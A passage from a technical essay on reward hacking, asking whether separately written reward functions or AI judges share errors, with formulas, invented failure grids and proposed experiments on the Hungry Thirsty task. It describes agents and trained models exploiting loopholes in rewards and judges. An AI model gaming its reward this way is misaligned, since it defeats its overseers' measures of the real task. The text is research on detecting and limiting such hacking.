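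Mixing model families does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving. But shared errors may not be the cause, because one of the four judges was the model being trained, and a single judge that becomes too generous can raise the average on its own.

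### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A designer can also accept that the reward is imperfect and limit how far the agent relies on it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts with one written reward and an existing reference policy whose behaviour is known. It assumes that the written and true rewards have correlation r over the situations the reference policy visits. The agent then learns the policy with the best worst-case performance across the true rewards consistent with r. The "correlated proxies" in the title are written rewards that correlate with the true reward, not with each other, so r describes a written reward's accuracy, while ρ describes the similarity between writers' errors.

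With rewards on a standard scale, the agent maximises

r × S − √(1 − r²) × √(D − S²),

where S is its average written reward and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. If r is 1, the second term disappears and the agent trusts the reward completely. The lower r is, the more the agent loses by doing things that the reference never did.

Liu and colleagues do not consider several writers, but the effective-number formula connects the two ideas. Suppose that the true reward has variance 1 and that the writers' errors are unrelated to it. Averaging their rewards gives

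(1 − r²)/r² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

so the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, √(1 − r²)/r, equals the standard deviation of the combined error. If σ is 1, a single writer gives a weight of 1. Three independent writers reduce it to 0.58, three with ρ = 0.2 to 0.68, and three with ρ = 0.77 only to 0.92. More independent writers would allow the agent to move further from the reference.

This penalty can stop an agent from exploiting a loophole that all the writers share, because it does not depend on disagreement between them. It fails if the reference already uses the loophole, and it may also stop the agent from discovering something much better than the reference. The method was designed to improve worst-case results, and in five simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, its worst-case results were better than those of ORPO, an earlier method that also keeps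 the agent near a reference. In the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models achieved only a limited improvement over the reference and had a lower worst-case result than the new method. Liu and colleagues had to choose r by trying several values, because calculating it requires the true reward.

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trusts a reward less when several value estimates differ or when human raters do. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in Singha's tests. The method assumes that an increasing function of this disagreement bounds the reward's error. However, a loophole that every rater scores the same produces no disagreement between raters. The experiments used synthetic raters, so they can't show how often real people share such errors.

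### When a second writer is worth the cost

Combining specifications can help even when their errors are far from independent. Voting reduced the failures of the students' programs by a factor of 19, although their errors were clearly dependent. With ρ = 0.2, adding a second writer raises the effective number of writers from 1 to 1.7, while adding an eleventh raises it by less than 0.1. Money for an eleventh similar writer would be better spent on a different kind of writer or on improving the existing ones.

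Diversity that comes from adding much worse members improves accuracy only slightly. Hossain and colleagues found that their strong judges shared few errors with their weak ones. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three best-known strong models scored 93.3% without the weak judges.

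Some judges seem to differ more than these results suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking work against rubrics. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional coding requirements as compulsory. But low overlap doesn't prove independence. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two models with independent errors would overlap by 11% at an error rate of 20% each, and by 18% at 30% each.

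A second reward can also help detect errors, which requires less independence than a vote. In the rough estimate for Hungry Thirsty, a second expert's reward still works in about 55% of the cases where the first expert's fails. Training an agent on each reward and comparing their behaviour could therefore catch more than half of the first expert's failures. Someone would still have to work out which agent was right, but that is easier than noticing a problem without any warning.

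Disagreement between specifications can also reveal loopholes private to one of them during training. When Coste and colleagues trained a model on the mean of an ensemble with clean labels, the variance between the members' scores grew almost threefold. An organiser could monitor this variance and pause training when it rises.

Agreement between specifications is much less informative when their errors are correlated. If two faulty Hungry Thirsty rewards always led to the same useless policy, agreement between two experts would raise the chance that a reward is valid from 65% to only about 75%. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. An organiser whose writers all agree still needs to watch the trained agent in the placements where their rewards are most likely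 to fail, such as those with food and water far apart.

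## How could the degree of independence be measured?

How much a second reward specification adds depends on how often it fails together with the first, and nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of this. Measuring it would start with a grid that has a row for each writer, a column for each case, and a mark wherever that writer's reward fails. In Hungry Thirsty, the columns would be the 12 placements of food and water.

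To explain why two writers failed together, an experimenter should keep not only the marks but also each writer's discount factor, earlier drafts, questions, reference material and spoken or written reasoning. The discount factor matters because it can change which policy is best. Recording the size of each failure and what the agent did would also help, because errors in opposite directions may cancel when someone combines the two rewards.

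### Why raw reward numbers mislead

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the best behaviour, so subtracting one writer's reward values from another's can exaggerate their disagreement. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtraction can also hide a disagreement. For example, the Hungry Thirsty rewards [0, 0, 0.01, 0.01] and [0, 0, −0.01, −0.01] differ by at most 0.02, but the first rewards eating and the second punishes it.

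Potential-based shaping, like rescaling, leaves the best behaviour alone. The writer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ then increases by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last states still count.

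For example, someone writing a reward for Hungry Thirsty could set Φ to 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 1, the agent gains a point when it quenches its thirst and loses the point when thirst returns. This changes the total for an episode by at most one point, so the agent has no reason to stand at the water. The water-bonus reward changes the task because it gives the agent half a point for every step it spends there, although its writer also wanted to encourage drinking.

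### Distances between reward functions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores rescaling and shaping. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of state s by one point, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by one point. Subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms do the same for the state the agent enters and for constants.

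The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues give an example in which EPIC detects a difference that would not show up in training. Two rewards for a small grid, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid the penalty for falling. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

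The measured distance depends heavily on which moves are sampled. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it gives a higher reward near one remote state than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 with a sample from random movement and 0.00005 with a sample from an expert. With a mixture of the two, which covered more of the maze, the distance was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly. If two writers leave the same loophole in a rarely visited place, their rewards could likewise look almost perfect on this measure.

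The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues also account for how the environment responds to actions. They are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and they give upper and lower bounds on how much an agent could lose by following one reward instead of the other. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

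This suits Hungry Thirsty, where the water-bonus reward works if the food is close and fails if it is far away. With a fixed sample of moves, EPIC gives the same distance from the task metric in every placement, while a STARC distance can change with the placement. But STARC distances are harder to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for a reversed reward was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the shaped copy as closer.

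*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC's standard form needs reward values for moves outside a learned reward's training data, and those values can be inaccurate. A written formula avoids this problem because anyone can evaluate it on any move.

Two writers' rewards can be close together because both are accurate or because both contain the same mistake. Distinguishing these cases is possible if the true reward is available. When two rewards' errors are unrelated, the correlation between the rewards equals the product of their correlations with the true reward. If each reward is at an EPIC distance of 0.3 from the true one (a correlation of 0.82), unrelated errors would give the two rewards a correlation of 0.82², or about 0.67, and a distance of 0.40. If the two rewards are only 0.1 apart, their correlation is 0.98 and they share most of their error.

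### Rankings of runs and losses after training

A person can often say which of two runs is better without being able to write down a true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues uses such judgements. It takes a set of pairs of runs and calculates

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only for the person.

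Their example is a car that can complete its trip, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing. The reward is 10 for completing the trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, so the gamble is worth 4 on average and ranks above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

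The same formula can compare two writers' rewards. Shaping does not affect the result as long as the runs in each pair have the same starting conditions. A small set of varied runs gives a fair approximation. Muslimani and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 54 Hungry Thirsty rewards, both from small sets of runs and from 1,200 runs. The average rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.83 with 12 runs, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100.

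In their user study, practitioners chose between reward functions much more reliably with this coefficient. Adding a chart of the disagreements raised the share of good choices only slightly, from 93% to 95%. Practitioners also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient (1.96 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.19 without it). The "expert" whose preferences they tried to match was the task metric, so the study does not show how well the method works when a person's rankings are inconsistent or mistaken.

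To measure independence, an experimenter should calculate this coefficient only after the writers have finished, so that they can't use it to adjust their rewards. If they all adjusted their rewards to match the same 12 runs, none of them would have feedback on anything those runs left out.

The most direct measure is the loss on the task metric, the gap between the best possible score and the score of an agent that follows the written reward. Gleave and colleagues note that a trained agent can be a misleading test of a reward, because training can fail even when the reward is good, and a bad reward can look good in one environment. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent will go to A, and the error will show only if A is blocked and the agent chooses C.

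Directly calculating the best policy avoids training failures, and repeating the calculation in many layouts makes a bad reward less likely to look good. The loss should be the main outcome because it measures harm. Distances and rankings are more useful for finding what two failed rewards have in common.

### Testing whether failures overlap

Nogueira and colleagues test two products at a time. If one fails on Fᵢ of T cases and the other on Fⱼ, and the failures fall on random cases, the expected number of shared failures is

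FᵢFⱼ/T.

They subtract this from the observed number and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of

FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)).

Knight and Leveson's z-test gave a single verdict on all 27 programs, whereas this one shows which pairs overlap.

The following invented results are for four writers and 12 layouts. Food and water are close together in layouts 1 to 6 and far apart in layouts 7 to 12. An F marks a failure.

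| Writer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | | | | F | F | F | F | | |
| B | | | | | | | | | F | F | F | |
| C | F | F | | | | | F | F | | | | |
| D | F | F | | | | | F | | | | | |

A and B fail on four and three layouts respectively, so one shared failure is expected, but they share two. One is also expected for C and D, but they share three. The standard deviation is 0.74 for both pairs, so z = 1.35 for A and B and 2.71 for C and D.

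The results look different if we treat near and far layouts separately:

| Pair | Shared failures | Expected from all 12 layouts together | Expected from near and far layouts separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C and D | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A and B fail only in the far layouts, where chance alone would produce 4 × 3/6 = 2 shared failures, so the difficulty of those layouts accounts for all of the overlap between A and B. It does not explain the overlap between C and D. If the failures of C and D fell at random within each group of layouts, the two would share three failures only once in 45 times, so they may have the same fault.

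Pooling all the cases therefore mixes two sources of overlap. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats all cases as equally difficult, so they analysed edge cases separately. Difficulty can still vary within each group, however. Their finding that 66% of pairs overlapped significantly on ordinary inputs is good evidence that programs fail together, but weaker evidence that particular programs share faults.

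Even a finer division of the cases can't fully separate faults from difficulty. If every writer makes the same mistake, the difficulty function is high for the affected layouts, and the grid doesn't show whether the cause is a common misconception or the layout itself. To find out, an experimenter has to change a suspected cause, such as the brief, and see whether the failures disappear.

The total overlap in errors is the relevant measure for safety, because the agent goes hungry whether its designers misread the same textbook or faced the same difficult layout. The estimate of total overlap should weight each layout by how often it will occur in use. The overlap that remains after adjusting for difficulty is more useful for finding causes.

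### How many writers a study needs

Thirty writers form 435 pairs, and each writer belongs to 29 of them, so one person with an unusual reward affects 29 pairs. Treating the pairs as separate observations would therefore make the average overlap look far more certain than it is. A better method is to draw 30 writers at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average overlap, leaving out any pair made up of a writer and their own copy. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average depends on which writers took part.

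One could avoid shared writers by putting each person in only one pair, but this is expensive. Suppose the experimenter checks each pair on a single random case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation φ between the two failures at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 7.84/φ² pairs. In the rough estimate from the Hungry Thirsty counts, rewards fail 35% of the time and two fail together 15.6% of the time. This gives

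φ = (0.156 − 0.35²) / (0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.15,

which would require about 360 pairs, or 720 writers.

Testing every reward in every layout requires far fewer people. Detecting a difference as large as the one between adjacent corners (17% failures) and opposite corners (53%) would take about 20 to 40 writers, depending on how many failed in both. Such a study can show that difficulty makes failures coincide, but it has much less power to detect a fault shared by a few writers.

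### First proposal: reanalyse the Hungry Thirsty data

The easiest experiment would use the data that Booth and colleagues published, with the 30 experts' submitted rewards as the sample. Muslimani and colleagues report that the public set contains 31 reward functions, so the first step would be to match them to participants.

The analyst would calculate the best policy for each reward in all 12 placements and record the loss. This would be worth doing twice, first with the discount factor each expert chose and then with 0.99 for everyone, to see whether the choice of discount factor causes some of the shared failures. Because 12 experts used the larger grid and 18 the smaller one, only pairs of experts who used the same grid are comparable, which leaves 66 + 153 = 219 pairs.

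Nobody can add controls against communication to a finished study. The experts had some reason to keep their ideas to themselves, since only the ten best agents earned a bonus, but colleagues at the same university could still have talked between sessions. If the records allow it, the analyst should compare pairs of experts from the same university with pairs from different ones. The analyst should also check whether the notebook the experts used contained example numbers that several of them might have copied.

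The main outcome is the joint failure rate divided by the rate expected under independence, with a 95% interval from resampling the writers. An interval that includes 1 and stays below 1.1 would support independence, while one entirely above 1 would count against it. The published counts make the second result more likely. Walking distances range from 3 to 9 steps on the small grid and from 5 to 16 on the large one, so a second analysis would compare only placements with similar distances. If joint failures still exceeded the expected rate, that would suggest shared faults, but with so few writers the result could well be inconclusive.

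### Second proposal: vary what the writers share

A larger experiment could estimate how much shared error comes from the brief, the available features, the learning algorithm and the writers' background. It might recruit 160 people, half of them reinforcement learning practitioners and half people who know the task but not the method. Each person would be randomly given one of two briefs, one of two feature lists and one of two algorithms for testing. Together with the two backgrounds, this makes 16 groups of ten. Everyone would write rewards for the same new tasks, each with many layouts and a hidden task metric.

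Because the design is balanced, the other conditions average out when the analyst compares pairs of writers who had the same brief with pairs who had different ones. A statistical model would include the writer, the layout, and the combination of each condition with each layout. The combinations matter most because they show whether a brief concentrates failures in the same layouts or raises the failure rate equally in all of them.

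Nogueira and colleagues similarly varied the models, languages and prompts used to write programs. On ordinary inputs, the average overlap score was 0.36 higher for programs from the same model than for programs from different models. Sharing a prompt style raised the score by only 0.03. An experiment on rewards could also use language models as writers, and vary the model family instead of the writers' professional backgrounds.

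With 80 people per brief, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 21 percentage points in the failure rate for one layout chosen in advance. If the two briefs produce failure rates that differ by d, the joint failure rate is d²/2 higher for pairs with the same brief than for pairs with different briefs. For failure rates of 24.5% and 45.5%, both writers fail in 13.4% of same-brief pairs and 11.1% of different-brief pairs. A brief can therefore have a large effect on individual writers while raising their joint failure rate by only about two percentage points.

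The tasks should be new, so that writers cannot copy a published reward. Writers would work in separate recorded sessions without web search or chatbots, and the organiser would answer questions only by correcting the brief. Afterwards, someone should compare the drafts for copied passages. It would also help to ask a few extra pairs of writers to discuss their rewards with each other. If the analysis could not detect dependence within those pairs, failing to detect it among the other writers would be only weak evidence that they were independent.

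The result would favour independence if writers who shared none of the four conditions failed together at most 10% more often than expected, with the whole 95% interval below that limit. If the whole interval were above zero excess, the result would count against independence and suggest that the task's difficulty or another shared influence contributed to the joint failures. The increase in joint failures among pairs who shared a condition would show how much that condition contributes.

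### Third proposal: test each reward on the other agents' hacks

The first two experiments use layouts that the experimenter chooses, but a trained agent searches for whatever its reward overrates, including rare situations like the one in Mirage. A third experiment would train an agent on each writer's reward and measure how often the other writers' rewards expose the agent's reward hacking.

The experimenter would need a reference behaviour, such as a simple policy that completes the task reasonably well. An agent counts as hacking if it scores above the reference on its own reward but below it on the hidden task metric. Another writer's reward exposes the hack if it also scores the agent below the reference. In Hungry Thirsty with food and water nine steps apart, the thirst-penalty and water-bonus agents would both score below the reference on the task metric, but neither reward would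 expose the other's agent, because both rewards give a higher score for staying at the water than for shuttling between food and water.

The experiment has to measure false alarms as well as detections, because a reward that scored every other behaviour below the reference would catch all the hacks but also flag excellent agents. It also needs a baseline miss rate. To estimate it, the experiment can use ordinary bad runs from partly trained agents, with task scores that match those of the hacking agents. If the rewards miss 30% of these runs and 30% of the hacks, there is no sign of shared loopholes. If they miss 30% of these runs but 70% of the hacks, the agents are finding errors that several writers share.

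Sixty writers with a failure rate of 35% would produce about 21 hacking agents. Checking each agent against the other 59 rewards gives 1,239 results. If these were independent observations, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But some hacks are easier to detect than others, and some rewards are better at detecting them. If the gap between the two miss rates varies with a standard deviation of 30 points between agents and 30 points between rewards, the margin is closer to 15 points.

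The 60 rewards could come from the second experiment, which has safeguards against communication and copying. Identical rewards should stay in the sample if records show that two people wrote them separately, since such coincidences are part of what the experiment measures. Each agent should also score well on the reward it was trained on, using several training algorithms where possible, so that failures to learn do not count as hacks.

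A clearly higher miss rate for hacks than for ordinary bad runs would count against independence. The result would favour independence if the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates included zero and excluded 20 percentage points, although a study of this size couldn't rule out a modest number of shared loopholes.

### Tasks without a known metric

All three proposals require a task metric, and a designer who has a reliable one may not need several writers. An experimenter could instead use test tasks that resemble the real one but have a known metric to measure dependence. For example, they could build a simulated delivery task, decide that broken parcels count heavily, and leave this out of the writers' brief. The results would apply to the real task only to the extent that the test task reproduces its difficulties.

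Human judgement could also replace the metric. People who did not write any of the rewards could rank a varied set of runs, and the alignment coefficient would show which rewards misorder the same runs. Gleave and colleagues suggest a related shortcut for cases where the true reward exists but takes substantial resources to evaluate, which is to build an approximate reward within a known distance ε of it. Any other reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the approximation plus ε. But if the judges or the builders of the approximation make the same mistakes as the reward writers, those mistakes will be counted as correct.

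Agreement among the writers is a poor substitute for a metric. Gleave and colleagues remark that when many reward models form clusters, the larger clusters are more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar result. This is reasonable if the methods make unrelated errors, but a study of independence can't assume that.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

When no metric is available, several reviewers can look for faults in one reward specification, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults they all missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the population.

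Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, describe how this works for software. If one reviewer finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

If two reviewers find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, they have found 25 different faults. The estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30, so about five remain to be found.

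This is the formula for expected overlap, rearranged to solve for the number of cases. When T is known, the overlap can be used to test whether failures are independent. When the total number of faults is unknown, estimating it requires assuming independence, so the same two lists can't also be used to test that assumption.

If the reviewers tend to notice the same faults, m is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose a specification has 60 faults. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing each of 30 obvious ones, but only a 10% chance for each of 30 subtle ones. On average, each finds 27 faults and they share 19.5:

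| | Average number of faults |
|---|---|
| Found by at least one reviewer | 34.5 |
| Estimated total, 27 × 27/19.5 | 37.4 |
| True total | 60 |
| Estimated number remaining | 2.9 |
| True number remaining | 25.5 |

The reviewers never spoke to each other, and their chances of finding any particular fault were independent. The error can arise simply because some faults are more obvious than others, just as differences in difficulty make separately written programs fail together.

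Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents, which resemble a brief more than program code does. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. They recommended a version that allows for some faults being easier to find than others.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of patients from overlapping records. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that two sources are not enough to test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, but found only one study that had used three databases. The doctors who record a case in French hospital data often also report it elsewhere, so these sources probably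 overlap more than independent sources would.

With three sources, statisticians can add terms to the model for dependence between particular pairs of sources, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* did. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) also questions the assumption that software reviewers work independently. To follow this approach, a designer could recruit at least four reviewers from different backgrounds and agree in advance on what counts as the same fault.

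These corrections still work only if someone has a chance of noticing each fault. If the brief that every reviewer reads doesn't say the parcels are fragile, and nobody thinks to ask, nobody will list the missing penalty for breakage. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.
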